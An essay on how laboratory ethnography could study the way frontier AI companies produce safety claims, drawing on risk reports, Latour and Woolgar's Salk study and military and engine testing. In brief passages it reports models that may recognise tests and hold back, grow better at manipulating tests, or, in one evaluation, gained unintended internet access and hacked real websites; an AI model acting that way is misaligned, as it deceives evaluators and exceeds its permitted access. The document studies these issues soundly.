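# What laboratory ethnography can reveal about how frontier AI companies make safety claims

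## Safety claims at AI companies and the study of laboratories

In laboratory ethnography, a researcher watches scientists and engineers work over months or years. Sociologists and anthropologists developed the method in the 1970s to find out how everyday laboratory work turns into accepted knowledge. Researchers can take the same approach to AI companies, which now publish statements about the dangers of their own products. For example, they could examine the work a company does between running its tests and publishing the sentence "the risk is very low".

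A frontier lab, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. These companies are businesses with customers, but they also run experiments on their models and report the results. A safety claim is a statement that a model, or its use, carries no more than a certain level of risk. A readiness claim is a statement that a system may go ahead to its next step, such as release or use inside the company. Companies usually make both claims together, since a company that finds the risk acceptable tends to go ahead.

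### The documents that carry the claims

A safety policy sets out in advance the levels of ability, called thresholds, at which a model would be dangerous, and what the company will do about them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by a nonprofit that tests frontier models, lists twelve developers with a published policy, though it predates the 2026 versions. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July, and version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) appeared in April. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dates from April 2025. In May 2026 the company added a separate framework to explain how its practices align with Californian and European law (OpenAI, 2026). In August it announced that it was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework* because it no longer fitted the systems under development (Constantin, 2026,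 *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

These policies began as voluntary promises, and lawmakers have since built on them. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the research institute GovAI, names California's SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act as laws that do so. Anthropic's early policies committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Its current policy separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not commit to following unilaterally. Thresholds now do less to constrain development, and the written argument about risk matters more.

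That argument appears in two further kinds of document. A system card accompanies a model and describes its tests and safeguards. In a risk report, the company argues for an overall level of risk. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, covering all its publicly deployed models and any internal ones that could pose significantly greater risks than their predecessors. It has to explain in the report whether the benefits justify the risks. Anthropic has also written reports on single models. In February 2026, it followed up a note in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6 with a report on sabotage, meaning actions by the model itself that could contribute to a later catastrophe. It put that risk at "very low but not negligible".

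### From a test to a published sentence

A safety claim starts with an evaluation, a test of what a model can do or tends to do. Google's staff run "early warning evaluations" before the first outside release of a new frontier model, unless the release is low-risk, such as one to a few trusted testers. They try to give the model suitable tools and enough computing time, because a model that fails with a careless prompt may succeed for someone who tries harder. This effort is called elicitation, and a low score means little without it. In a 2024 review of its policy's first year, Anthropic disclosed that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason in writing or taking the best of several attempts (Anthropic, 2026). The company judged that the tests were still unlikely to have missed much.

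Staff then compare the results with a threshold, which is a long verbal definition. For example, a model crosses Anthropic's threshold for automated research if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. The threshold also counts as crossed if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is a plausible cause. If a normal year brings three times the computing power and a threefold gain in the efficiency of algorithms, the combined gain is 3 × 3 = 9, and a year at double speed would bring 9 × 9 = 81. To apply the definition, somebody has to estimate how fast progress would have been without much help from AI, and then decide how much of the difference comes from automation and how much from extra staff or hardware, because no test of a model measures either quantity directly.

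Google and Anthropic both acknowledge that their safety assessments are partly subjective. Google expects "some level of subjective analysis". Anthropic announced in February 2026 that Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of the research threshold, but added that ruling this out took assessments "more subjective than we would like".

Companies can also change their thresholds. Google sets alert thresholds to warn its staff before a model reaches a critical level. If a model sets off an alert but staff judge that it is still far from that level and that the risk is acceptable, they may reset the alert. In May 2026, Anthropic reworded its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons to match more closely the threat it had in mind. Either change may be a sensible correction of a badly placed threshold, but outsiders can't easily tell a correction from a change made to accommodate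 a model. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on Anthropic's August report, expects frontier labs to find a way around any threshold that a model crosses in a way that seems harmless. He also expects them to act on a model that is plainly dangerous but has not technically crossed a threshold.

OpenAI made this comparison publicly for its Astra model. The company has two thresholds. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that a model at the High level needs sufficient safeguards before deployment, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development. In August 2026, OpenAI thought that Astra might be Critical for cybersecurity and paused work on the model. After further evaluations, and presumably some argument over how to interpret them, it decided that Astra was Critical. *Path to Astra*, which OpenAI published on September 1, explains that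 with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step.

Internal review comes next. At Anthropic, in-house experts assess the risks and draft the report, and colleagues comment on weak methods and missing evidence. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, receive the draft and comments and decide whether the assessment is adequate and what follows for development and release. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that takes part in oversight, normally learn of the decision afterwards. They have to approve the report only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other companies' models pose anyway. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of internal leaders makes recommendations, the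 company's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the result. In both companies, the executives responsible for the product also make the final decision on whether the evidence for its safety is good enough.

Anthropic may redact a report before publishing it for legal reasons, to protect trade secrets or privacy, or to keep dangerous details from the public. It promises to disclose every redaction, and the table of contents of its February 2026 risk report lists one appendix simply as redacted. At least 200 employees receive the full text. The internal comments, where disagreement would show, go to the board and the trust, but the policy does not provide for their publication.

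The August 2026 report shows how much the last step can affect a safety claim. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Mowshowitz went through the argument claim by claim and reads it as leading to "very low", with the company then choosing "low" because its uncertainty had grown. He agrees with that choice and points to an evaluation in which models had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times and in three incidents hacked real websites, which Anthropic noticed only in a later review. Readers can follow the stated reasoning in the published report, but it would take someone who was in the room to explain who first proposed changing the word and what would have been enough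 to keep "very low".

### Why testing leaves room for judgement

The reasons for all this judgement are partly technical. In *Security practices in AI development*, Spelda and Stritecky (2025) argue that the available tools cannot deliver the guarantees that the public and regulators want. One tool is training on human preferences. People rank a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the rankings, and developers train the first model to score well on those predictions. The other is red teaming, in which testers attack the model to find harmful behaviour that the training missed. But people rank inconsistently, the second model may generalise wrongly from their rankings, and no set of attacks covers everything a general-purpose model can do.

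Spelda and Stritecky compare the problem with ordinary software, where the number of possible paths through a program grows exponentially with its branches. Thirty yes-or-no branches in a row allow more than a billion paths, so testers can only sample them. To draw conclusions about the whole program from that sample, they have to assume something about how its errors are distributed, which they do not know.

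Spelda and Stritecky argue that security practices, rather than proven ability, made the companies' safety claims acceptable. These practices include the routines of aligning models and attacking them, and the announcements of research programmes that promise to deal with the remaining problems. They borrow the idea of securitization from the political sociologist Didier Bigo, using it here to mean the process by which people who manage a risk create a space in which they can pronounce on what is safe. On this view, the routines calm unease about the private development of powerful models, whether or not they close the gap between what the tools can do and what the companies guarantee.

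The technical half of this argument is strong against a guarantee that a model will never fail, but weaker against a claim that failure is unlikely. A company that calls a risk "very low" is making the second kind of claim, and engineers in other fields routinely rely on samples. The companies have also become more careful about what they promise. Anthropic's policy now refers to making "a strong argument". OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, presents the safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument about risk used in aviation and nuclear power, as something to work towards. The sociological half is a hypothesis about what persuades people, which Spelda and Stritecky support with published research and company announcements. Testing it would require observing who becomes convinced, and by what.

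### What an ethnographer does

Ethnographers study a group by observing it first-hand over a long period, interviewing its members and reading its documents. In a laboratory, the ethnographer sits in on meetings, follows experiments and writes field notes the same day, recording who was there, what was on the screen, what objections people raised and what happened to them. These observations improve the interviews, because the researcher can ask about a particular meeting instead of "the process". Ethnographers also collect dated drafts, which can show when a doubtful sentence became a firm one. Bruno Latour and Steve Woolgar, who studied hormone researchers at the Salk Institute in California, traced such a change mainly through published papers and interviews, since the field had settled the claim years before Latour arrived. The stay has to be long, both because people take a while to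 stop performing for a visitor and because the work runs in cycles. At a company that issues a risk report every three to six months, a one-year stay would cover two to four reports.

A finished paper presents the work in the order of its argument. It leaves out the explanation that the group believed for a month and then dropped, and the moment when someone said the evidence was good enough. System cards leave out the same kind of history. When a model scores badly on a dangerous task, it may lack the ability, the testers may have failed to bring it out, or the model may have recognised the test and held back. The system card gives the interpretation the staff settled on, perhaps with a qualifier. Field notes would also record the other interpretations and why people abandoned them.

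The sociologist Karin Knorr Cetina, who compared particle physicists with molecular biologists, uses the term epistemic culture for the instruments, habits of proof, division of labour and sense of when to stop checking that a field relies on to decide what it knows. These differ between fields. *What Is a Laboratory?* (Knorr Cetina, 1999) gives the example of the Paris clinics of the late eighteenth century. Before the clinics, doctors examined patients at home, in front of opinionated relatives, and depended on the patient's own story. The clinics gave doctors many patients to compare, colleagues to consult and a dissection room, and they came to see illness as damage inside the body, with symptoms as its outward signs. The doctors changed too, since hearing and seeing now mattered more than skill in conversation. An ethnographer applying this idea to a frontier lab would look at what the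 staff accept as evidence without discussion, and whose reading of it they trust.

Her account of staged experiments is even closer to the testing of AI models. Prussian generals fought battles with toy armies on a sand table, and psychologists who study juries give students a mock case to decide. The researchers take great care to make the imitation resemble the real thing, yet critics can still ask what difference the artificial setting makes, and often nobody knows. AI evaluations raise the same question, with the added difficulty that models may become better at detecting and manipulating tests, as Anthropic warns in its policy.

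Sociologists say that scientists "construct" facts, meaning that scientists work results, arguments and decisions into an accepted statement. This does not imply that the statement is false, or that any other would have served as well. The Paris doctors needed a dissection room and a new definition of illness before they could treat a lesion as the site of a disease, but the lesions were there in the bodies. People construct both sound and unsound safety claims, so evidence that a company's staff argued over a rating would not settle whether the rating is right.

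### Audits, journalism and surveys

Auditors can check whether the evidence supports a claim. METR (2026) did this for one section of Anthropic's February risk report, which argued that the catastrophic risk from models automating research and development was very low. After seeing some non-public material, METR found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion, and it criticised the rigour of the analysis. Anthropic's policy also provides for a narrower outside review roughly once a year, which checks whether the company followed its main procedures but not whether the outcome was right.

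An ethnographer reading the same report would ask how people at the company chose that evidence for the claim, who objected, and why those who approved the argument thought it was sufficient. The answers could not overturn METR's finding, but they might explain why capable people approved an argument that outside reviewers found inadequate, and indicate whether the next report is likely to have the same fault.

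Journalists ask what happened and what the public ought to know, usually on deadline and with help from sources who have their own reasons to talk. Surveys measure how common a view or practice is. A survey could show that a third of a safety team doubts a rating, but not what the doubters did when the rating came up for approval. These methods sometimes overlap with ethnography. Some reporters spend months with one organisation, and the embedded assessors in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* work on site, as an ethnographer would, but ask an auditor's question.

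Ethnography has its own limitations. It covers only one or a few groups, and it usually requires permission from the organisation being studied, which may also want a say over what is published. The observer also needs enough technical knowledge to understand the company's evaluations, since without it they can record a dispute about an evaluation in full and still not understand the disagreement.

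## The Salk Institute: how a tentative statement became a fact

In October 1975 Bruno Latour, a young French philosopher, moved into an office in a hormone laboratory at the Salk Institute in La Jolla, California. By his own later account, he knew no science and spoke poor English. He finished his fieldwork in August 1977, and two months later Roger Guillemin, who ran the laboratory, won a Nobel Prize. Latour wrote up the study with Steve Woolgar, an English sociologist.

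*Laboratory Life* (Latour and Woolgar, 1979) reports that a senior member of the institute gave Latour office space, entry to most discussions, full use of the laboratory's archives and a part-time job as a technician. Latour took notes openly, interviewed every member of the group, and collected drafts, letters, memoranda and data sheets. He also discussed early drafts of his work with the scientists. The book leaves out anecdotes that he and Woolgar thought might cause social or political trouble, so it may be gentler than the field notes. Jonas Salk, the institute's founder, had doubts about parts of the argument, but wrote in his introduction that scientists should encourage more studies of this kind.

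### From rats to a curve

Latour noticed early on that the laboratory had two halves. People with doctorates read, wrote and telephoned in the offices, while technicians handled rats, chemicals and machines at the benches. Every evening the technicians carried piles of documents from the benches to the offices, and about every ten days the secretaries posted an article. About 25 people worked there on a budget of $1.5 million a year. Latour calculated that each article cost $60,000 in 1975 and $30,000 in 1976.

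To see what the money bought, he followed the bioassays, which measure a substance by its effect on living tissue. Technicians injected rats, drew off samples at set times, and spent days labelling, mixing and chilling the tubes. A machine then turned the samples into a sheet of figures, and the technicians threw away the tubes, which had taken a week's work and several hundred dollars to produce. A computer processed the figures, a technician plotted the results as a curve, and the researchers discussed its peaks. A few days later a neater version of the curve went into a paper.

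Latour and Woolgar call such an arrangement an inscription device, meaning any apparatus, or combination of apparatus, that turns a material substance into a figure or diagram that people in the offices can use directly. Whether equipment qualifies depends on how it is used. A bioassay for one hormone is a single device, even though it takes five people three weeks and fills several rooms. The counting machine alone doesn't qualify, because nobody can use its raw output in an argument. A set of scales is an inscription device when someone uses it to learn about a new compound, but not when someone weighs out powder. An AI evaluation fits the definition fairly well, since its prompts, software and grading rules turn a model's behaviour into a score that staff can print in a system card.

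Once the researchers had a curve, they talked about the hormone and forgot how they had produced the curve. They stopped mentioning the technicians' skill and the antisera, which had to come from particular goats at particular times of year. Some of this forgetting is necessary, since nobody could discuss a hormone while also re-examining the physics of the counter. But as a result, a weakness in one of the steps may go unnoticed until somebody has a reason to check it.

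The scientists were angry when Latour described them as people who mostly read and wrote. They said this made them sound like any other writers, and that what mattered was that they were writing about something.

### Five types of statement

Latour couldn't follow the science in the group's papers, so he looked at their grammar. He sorted the statements into five types by how much doubt or explanation came with them. The examples here come from the laboratory's conversations and from books and articles in its field. The hypothalamus is a region at the base of the brain, and the pituitary is the gland just below it.

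| Type | How it appears | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A conjecture, usually in private talk or at the end of a paper | A colleague "has suggested that in goldfish the hypothalamus has an inhibitory effect" on a hormone |
| 2 | A claim, with words about how good the evidence is | "There is a large body of evidence to support the concept" that the brain controls the pituitary |
| 3 | An assertion that still carries a source or a mild qualifier | "Oxytocin is generally assumed to be produced by the neurosecretory cells" in one part of the brain |
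| 4 | A plain assertion, as in a textbook | "Ribosomal proteins begin to bind to pre-RNA soon after its transcription starts" |
| 5 | Something that insiders don't bother to state | A rat on a certain kind of drug stays put on a vertical wire mesh, while an untreated rat climbs down |

The rat example came up only because a scientist from another field asked what a "grid test" was. The speaker, taken aback, stopped to explain it in the tone of a teacher reading from a textbook, then went back to the argument.

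A statement moves up the scale as people drop its qualifiers. "The structure of GH.RH was reported to be X" is type 3, and "The structure of GH.RH is X" is type 4. Colleagues can also move a statement down. A researcher the book calls K described a test in which something seemed to have blocked the effect of a hormone called LH. John, a colleague, pointed out that melatonin inhibits LH, so K might simply be measuring melatonin. K had assumed otherwise without saying so, and now that assumption was open to question. K replied by doubting the melatonin data, which added a qualifier to the fact John had used.

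Similar exchanges took place in print. One referee called an author's conclusion "premature" and listed three papers that counted against it. John strengthened his own earlier findings by writing that they "have now been confirmed in other laboratories". Latour and Woolgar also traced the citations of one of the group's papers, which reported that a synthetic hormone worked as well in rats as the natural one. Other scientists cited it 62 times between 1974 and 1977. In 31 of those citations, they simply used its conclusion as a fact in their introductions. Four papers added new data supporting it, and only one raised doubts.

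Latour and Woolgar admit that grammar is only a clue to how far a statement has become accepted as fact. A reference can weaken a statement by reminding readers that somebody made the claim, or strengthen it by showing that the claim has support. When a qualifier disappears between two drafts of a hormone paper or a company's risk report, an ethnographer still has to find out why.

### How TRF got its structure

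The book's main example is thyrotropin releasing factor (TRF), a hormone whose structure scientists had settled in 1969. By 1962 researchers agreed that the brain controls the release of thyrotropin, the hormone with which the pituitary drives the thyroid gland. They supposed that the hypothalamus did this by sending the pituitary a substance, which Guillemin's group called TRF, but nobody knew what it was made of. Latour and Woolgar drew on papers, interviews and the archives of the two groups that led the search.

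Guillemin decided to find TRF's chemical structure no matter how much money and work it took. He could instead have kept studying its effects with impure extracts, as most physiologists did, or waited for cheaper methods of chemical analysis. A hypothalamus contains so little TRF that his group and its main rival, led by Andrew Schally, had to process the brains of millions of slaughtered animals.

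In 1963 Guillemin published a review with fourteen criteria that researchers would have to meet before claiming a new releasing factor. Few laboratories had the equipment or range of skills to meet them, and most earlier work on such factors did not meet them. Schibuzawa, a researcher in Japan, had already claimed to have isolated TRF and had published a list of its amino acids. He wrote no new papers after 1962. Schreiber, in Czechoslovakia, could not get enough brain tissue and had to wait half a year for radioactive iodine from England. In England, a chemist working for the physiologist Geoffrey Harris gave up because he knew how much money the Americans had.

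Latour and Woolgar argue that Guillemin's new standards turned Schibuzawa's acceptable claim into a wrong one. Later work confirmed his claim, apart from the list of amino acids. But other laboratories had found no activity in his samples, and by one account he didn't come when a laboratory invited him to repeat his experiments. That would have counted against him under the old standards too. The argument works better for Schreiber and for Harris's chemist, who dropped out largely because they couldn't afford to compete.

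The work then went wrong. Guillemin's group had assumed that TRF was a peptide, a short chain of amino acids. But none of the peptide-splitting enzymes they tried destroyed it, and their purest sample contained hardly any amino acids. In 1966 they suggested that TRF might not be a simple peptide. Schally had just found three amino acids in equal amounts in his sample, but they made up only 30 per cent of its weight. He trusted Guillemin's suggestion more than his own result. He had compounds synthesized with the three amino acids in every possible order, found that none of them worked, and concluded that the other 70 per cent must be essential.

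By the end of 1968 the American funding agencies were losing patience. They summoned the researchers to a meeting in Tucson in January 1969, warning that they might withdraw the money. Guillemin, who was just getting new results, tried to postpone it. At the meeting Burgus, a chemist in his group, reported an analysis of one milligram of newly purified TRF. It contained the same three amino acids in nearly equal amounts, and this time they made up 80 per cent of the weight. TRF was probably a peptide after all, and the researchers now decided it was unsurprising that the enzymes had failed to break up this particular peptide. Schally realised that he had been on the right track in 1966.

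Three different amino acids can form a chain in six orders. Burgus tested all six and, like Schally, found that none was active. This time the group concluded that the chain needed a chemical change at one end. They modified all six chains, and one became active. Latour and Woolgar use this to show that what follows logically from a result depends on what people already believe. They are right, but the group had a good reason to change its belief, because the new sample was much purer.

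The group still had to show that the natural hormone had the same structure as the synthetic one. They compared the two by chromatography, which separates substances by how far they travel through a material, and saw small differences. A further change at the other end of the chain removed most of these differences. In July 1969 Burgus and his colleagues nevertheless wrote that TRF did not have this structure. Schally's group looked at similar evidence, treated the remaining differences as unimportant, and concluded in a paper submitted in September that the two substances were identical. Schally's group was right, but the two groups were still arguing over the credit years later.

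Burgus wanted evidence from a mass spectrometer, which gives information about a molecule's atomic structure. Many substances might behave alike in chromatography, but very few would give the same result in this machine. The natural hormone would not vaporise, so the chemists spent months finding a way to get it into the spectrometer. They succeeded in September 1969, and nobody in the field could see a significant difference between the results for the natural hormone and the synthetic compound. Researchers stopped writing that TRF was "similar to" the synthetic compound and began to write that it "is" Pyro-Glu-His-Pro-NH2, the chemical name for the three amino acids with both ends modified.

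After that, researchers soon stopped mentioning most of the work behind the name. Fewer than 25 people had written the 64 papers on isolating TRF between 1962 and 1970. By 1975 there were 698 articles with the hormone's name in the title, many by people who had played no part in the search. When later authors cited the isolation work, almost 80 per cent of their citations were to eight papers from 1969 and early 1970, and they cited even those less often as the years passed. Thousand-page textbooks gave the discovery a few lines. For most researchers TRF was now a white powder they ordered from a chemical company, and they mentioned its origin only to name the supplier.

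### Was TRF made or found?

The idea that scientists construct facts has been the most disputed part of the book, because it seems to leave nature out. Latour and Woolgar sometimes invite this reading, as when they write that a substance "could not be said to exist" without the apparatus that separates it from everything else. Taken literally, this would mean that TRF had no effect on the thyroid before the 1960s.

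They reply that to call TRF constructed is "not to deny its solidity as a fact". Button is critical of their approach in *A tale of two laboratories*, but he accepts that they aren't denying the existence of physical objects. He reads them as saying that scientists construct what an object means, which is more defensible, though less startling, than saying that scientists construct the object itself.

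Money, standards of proof and trust in Guillemin all affected which questions TRF researchers asked, who could afford to answer them, and when they accepted an answer. Nothing in the history suggests that they could have settled on a different structure for TRF. Guillemin's authority led Schally to doubt his own result for about two years, but the wrong compounds still didn't work in the bioassay.

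A commentator named Tilley argued in 1981 that the book supported Karl Popper, because Latour had watched scientists spend huge sums attacking each other's results. Popper held that science advances when scientists try to refute its claims. In the second edition, Latour and Woolgar call Tilley's reading plausible and admit that nothing in their book could force a reader to prefer their own. They never claimed that their account was more reliable than the scientists' own. Their first draft included a sentence in which they asked readers not to take its contents seriously, but the publisher made them remove it.

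### How much science the observer needs

Michael Lynch, a sociologist who studied a neuroscience laboratory in 1975 and 1976, objected instead that Latour's observer couldn't do the laboratory's work competently or understand its technical reports, and so was cut off from what the scientists were reasoning about. An observer who can't tell a good objection from a bad one may attribute the outcome of an argument to status or persuasion because those are the parts he can follow.

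Latour and Woolgar chose this distance deliberately. Scientists tend to explain a discovery by pointing to the fact they discovered, and an observer who adopts that explanation can't ask how the fact came to be accepted. Latour and Woolgar also acknowledged that the ignorant "observer" is partly fictional, and they questioned whether anyone could draw a firm line between insiders and outsiders. By 1986 they cared less about distance and thought an observer could work closely with the scientists. Their own book suggests they were right. The early chapters, in which the observer understands almost nothing, are good on paperwork and routine, but Latour and Woolgar could not have written the TRF chapter without learning what the enzyme tests and the mass spectrometer could show.

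Lynch's approach came from ethnomethodology, which studies how people organise their activities and make them understandable to one another. Button, who writes as a supporter, says that Lynch paid attention to talk about artifacts, which are features produced by the instruments or procedures rather than the specimen. Scientists normally take their methods for granted, but they start to discuss them when they suspect an artifact. Lynch also studied their "shop talk", in which one scientist would describe an object, another would disagree, and the first would change the description until they could agree. He thought this could reveal something new about the object itself.

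Button complains that Latour and Woolgar assert that scientists make and unmake facts in conversation without showing how they do it. Latour and Woolgar had little chance to show this, because the laboratory's rules did not let them make transcripts and they had to reconstruct conversations from notes. Lynch's analysis depends on exactly what people said and in what order, so a study like his would be impossible at a company that banned recording, though one like Latour's could still be done.

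### Why "social" disappeared from the subtitle

Latour and Woolgar subtitled the first edition *The Social Construction of Scientific Facts*, but dropped the word "social" from the second edition in 1986. They explained that earlier sociologists had used "social" for things like careers and institutions, as opposed to the technical content of science. Latour and Woolgar had come to think that every interaction in a laboratory was social, down to a pen drawing a line on graph paper, so the word no longer distinguished anything. The change also discourages the common mistake of looking for the social part of a decision only in ambition or office politics. Burgus's choice to wait for the mass spectrometer, for example, was both a technical judgement and a choice about what would convince his colleagues.

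### Trying it again in another laboratory

All of this comes from one laboratory in the 1970s, yet people have cited the book thousands of times, often as evidence about science in general. Havstad (2020) points out in *Forty Years after Laboratory Life* that what happens in one laboratory may not happen in any other. She set out to test how far the findings generalize by repeating the study.

She spent just over two years observing a gene expression laboratory, also at the Salk Institute, visiting almost every week and conducting 21 interviews around 2010. She did not return to Guillemin's laboratory because a group chasing a Nobel Prize is very different from the same group after winning one. She chose a prestigious laboratory at a similar stage, wanting it to be enough like the original that the findings might reappear but different enough for their reappearance to be meaningful.

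Much of the original account was still accurate. People still moved between bench and desk, swapped samples and argued over drafts, although laptops had replaced the typists. The scientists still treated credibility as a kind of capital, which they earned with results and used to get grants and jobs. The head of the laboratory mentioned the Nobel Prize fourteen times in the first hour of an interview.

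The five types of statement worked too, although a statement's type depended partly on who was reading it. Havstad took a sentence from a review article about the group of genes that determines how the body responds to certain signals. She judged that members of the laboratory would call it a fact, type 4, while rivals would call it a claim, type 2. Scientists in other fields might see it as a conjecture or as false. An observer who asks only the people who wrote a statement will therefore get too high a rating.

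The scientists again said they were solving puzzles, and they objected as strongly as Guillemin's group had to the idea that they constructed facts. Havstad counts this disagreement as part of the successful replication, since the theory fitted badly in the same places as before.

The result is encouraging but narrow. Both laboratories did well-funded molecular biology at the same institute, and Havstad started with Latour and Woolgar's categories, which made it easier to find what they had found. She also did not trace one particular fact from conjecture to textbook, so the replication doesn't test their history of TRF.

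The work behind a claim also disappeared from view at another laboratory. *The Mysterious Morphology of Immiscible Liquids* (1982), by Sal Restivo and Michael Zenzen, describes two years in a chemistry laboratory where researchers mixed benzene and water by shaking test tubes by hand. Scientists who heard about the work objected strongly to the shaking. According to *Laboratories*, a set of lecture notes from New York University's engineering school, the chemists wrote "hand-shaking" in the manuscript they submitted, but this had become "externally applied agitation" in the published paper.

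Frontier labs may work differently. Both Salk laboratories sent samples of their substances to other researchers, who could try them in their own experiments. AI companies sometimes make safety claims about models that nobody outside the company can use yet, so a weak claim may go unchallenged for longer.

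## Missile guidance and jet engines: what a test shows about use

Outsiders could not check the accuracy of a nuclear missile either. In 1980 the US Air Force expected half the warheads from its Minuteman III missiles to land within 200 yards of their targets in the Soviet Union, although it had never fired one there. In *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), Donald MacKenzie, a sociologist at the University of Edinburgh, studied how people arrived at such a number and why some trusted it more than others did.

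MacKenzie worked from archives, technical papers and interviews with guidance engineers, military officers and officials, including former Secretaries of Defense. He did not observe the work directly, as Latour had. He belonged to the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament. In the interview *STS and its Challenging Obligations* (Schyfter and MacKenzie, 2018), he recalled that his interviewees risked criminal penalties if they let a secret slip, and that he could not accept their hospitality and then denounce them. The political theorist Langdon Winner criticised him for not condemning the weapons. MacKenzie thought that seeing the world as his interviewees did had changed both him and his writing, and readers of such a study should bear that influence in mind.

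### How the Air Force worked out its accuracy

A ballistic missile steers only while its rockets burn. Gyroscopes and accelerometers sense its movement, and a computer compares this with the planned path and corrects the difference. Once the rockets stop, the warhead falls freely, like a shell from a gun. The instruments cannot distinguish the pull of gravity from the missile's own acceleration, so engineers have to supply the computer with figures for the earth's gravity along the route. Errors in those figures send the missile off course.

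The Air Force fired test missiles from Vandenberg in California to Kwajalein lagoon in the Marshall Islands and measured where the warheads fell. Engineers express accuracy as the circular error probable, the radius of the circle around the target in which half the warheads should land. The bias is the distance between the target and the centre of the scatter. Richard Garwin, a physicist and former presidential adviser, wrote in The New York Review of Books in 1980 that engineers adjusted the instruments after each test shot to compensate for the miss, until the shots landed in the prescribed area. But the bias changed whenever they fired a new model or altered the range slightly, and nobody had been able to calculate the change beforehand.

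Bias matters because firing more missiles does not average it out. Suppose half the warheads land within 200 yards of the centre of the scatter. If that centre lies 300 yards from the target, only about one warhead in six will land within 200 yards of it, assuming the scatter follows a bell curve. Officials gave the older Titan II an 11 per cent chance of destroying a missile silo with one shot and a 21 per cent chance with two. The second figure follows if the two shots miss independently (1 − 0.89 × 0.89 = 0.21). Missiles with the same bias would tend to miss together, so the second shot would add less.

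In a war the missiles would fly north, over the Pole, through gravity and weather that the test flights had not encountered. Garwin thought that neither superpower could be sure of having removed the bias on a route it had never used. In 1974 James Schlesinger, then Secretary of Defense, had told a Senate subcommittee that the test range had produced fairly precise results, but that nobody could know "what degrees of accuracy would be achieved in the real world". A colonel at the Defense Department replied to Garwin that gravity and the atmosphere were "unimportant if we have done our homework right". Both sides accepted that the test shots had landed where the Air Force reported, but they disagreed about whether the Pacific route was enough like the polar one.

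Critics also doubted that a missile sitting in a silo would perform as well as one that technicians had prepared for a test. Ernest Fitzgerald, a former Air Force official, recalled a Pentagon meeting in January 1967 at which the general in charge of Minuteman II admitted that about 40 per cent of the new missiles were out of action because their guidance systems had failed. Twenty years later the Air Force acknowledged concern that recent MX missile tests had been less accurate than earlier ones, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Air Force Defends MX as Best Missile System in World*. The five most recent tests had all used production missiles. The general who oversaw the programme insisted that the MX was still more accurate than its specification required.

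More realistic tests were hard to arrange. In 1962 an American submarine launched a Polaris missile with a live nuclear warhead, in a test called Frigate Bird, but the following year the Partial Test Ban Treaty outlawed nuclear explosions in the atmosphere. Defenders of the accuracy figures had some independent evidence, since satellites had measured the earth's gravity over the Pole fairly well. They had less evidence about what the upper atmosphere would be like on the day of a war. MacKenzie argued that the figures depended on test ranges, models and assumptions as well as on where the warheads fell. He never claimed that the engineers had made the figures up.

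### The certainty trough

MacKenzie found that the guidance engineers, who knew what assumptions had gone into the accuracy figures, often had private doubts about applying them to war. Officers and officials who supported the missile programme but did not produce the figures were more confident. People outside the programme who opposed it or preferred another weapon, such as the bomber, had the most doubt. On a graph of uncertainty against distance from the work, the line starts at a moderate level, dips for the committed users and then climbs steeply. MacKenzie called this dip the certainty trough.

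He returned to the idea in *The Certainty Trough* (1998) and cited several studies that suggested the same pattern. Collins and Pinch, in *The Golem at Large*, also find that people with more direct experience of a technical dispute are often less sure who is right. But the graph is only a sketch, and nobody has measured its axes. It also sorts people partly by attitude, because the critics at the far end are placed there as opponents of the programme, so their doubts are unsurprising.

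If the certainty trough holds at a frontier lab, the staff who ran an evaluation should doubt its results more than the executives who read them in a summary table. An ethnographer could test this by asking both groups how confident they are in the same number. If the executives were more confident, the ethnographer could then find out which of the testers' reservations had not reached them. But the testers may have their own reasons for confidence, especially if they designed the evaluation.

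### Firing birds into jet engines

Engineers can at least test a jet engine on the ground. Before the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves a new engine, the manufacturer must show that it can swallow birds safely. John Downer, a sociologist, published a study of these tests in 2007 and described them again in *Epistemological Chicken* (2009). Engineers bolt the engine to an outdoor stand, run it at high power and fire dead birds into it from a compressed-air cannon. One test uses a single four-pound bird, or an eight-pound bird for very large engines. Other tests use volleys of eight birds weighing a pound and a half each, or sixteen weighing three ounces each.

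The large bird may wreck the engine, but the engine must not catch fire, disintegrate or throw pieces of blade through its casing, and the operator must still be able to shut it down. After a volley of smaller birds, the engine must retain at least three-quarters of its power and keep running for five minutes. These results need interpretation. An engine that seems to have failed may pass if two birds hit the same blade, because the FAA considers that unrepresentative, and one that survives may fail if the birds missed the intended point.

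The rules specify a bird's weight but not its species. Chickens are cheap, so engineers use them instead of the ducks and gulls that aircraft hit. Birds of the same weight can differ in shape and density, which changes the "slice mass", the amount of bird that a blade cuts through. After an engine sucked in a cormorant in 2004, American Airlines attributed the heavy damage to cormorants being meatier and bonier than other birds. The FAA prefers freshly killed birds, because frozen ones may contain ice or lose moisture as they thaw. But General Electric fired four thawed geese when it tested its engine for the Boeing 787 at its own site in Ohio, Discover reported. No front fan blade broke, and the engine passed.

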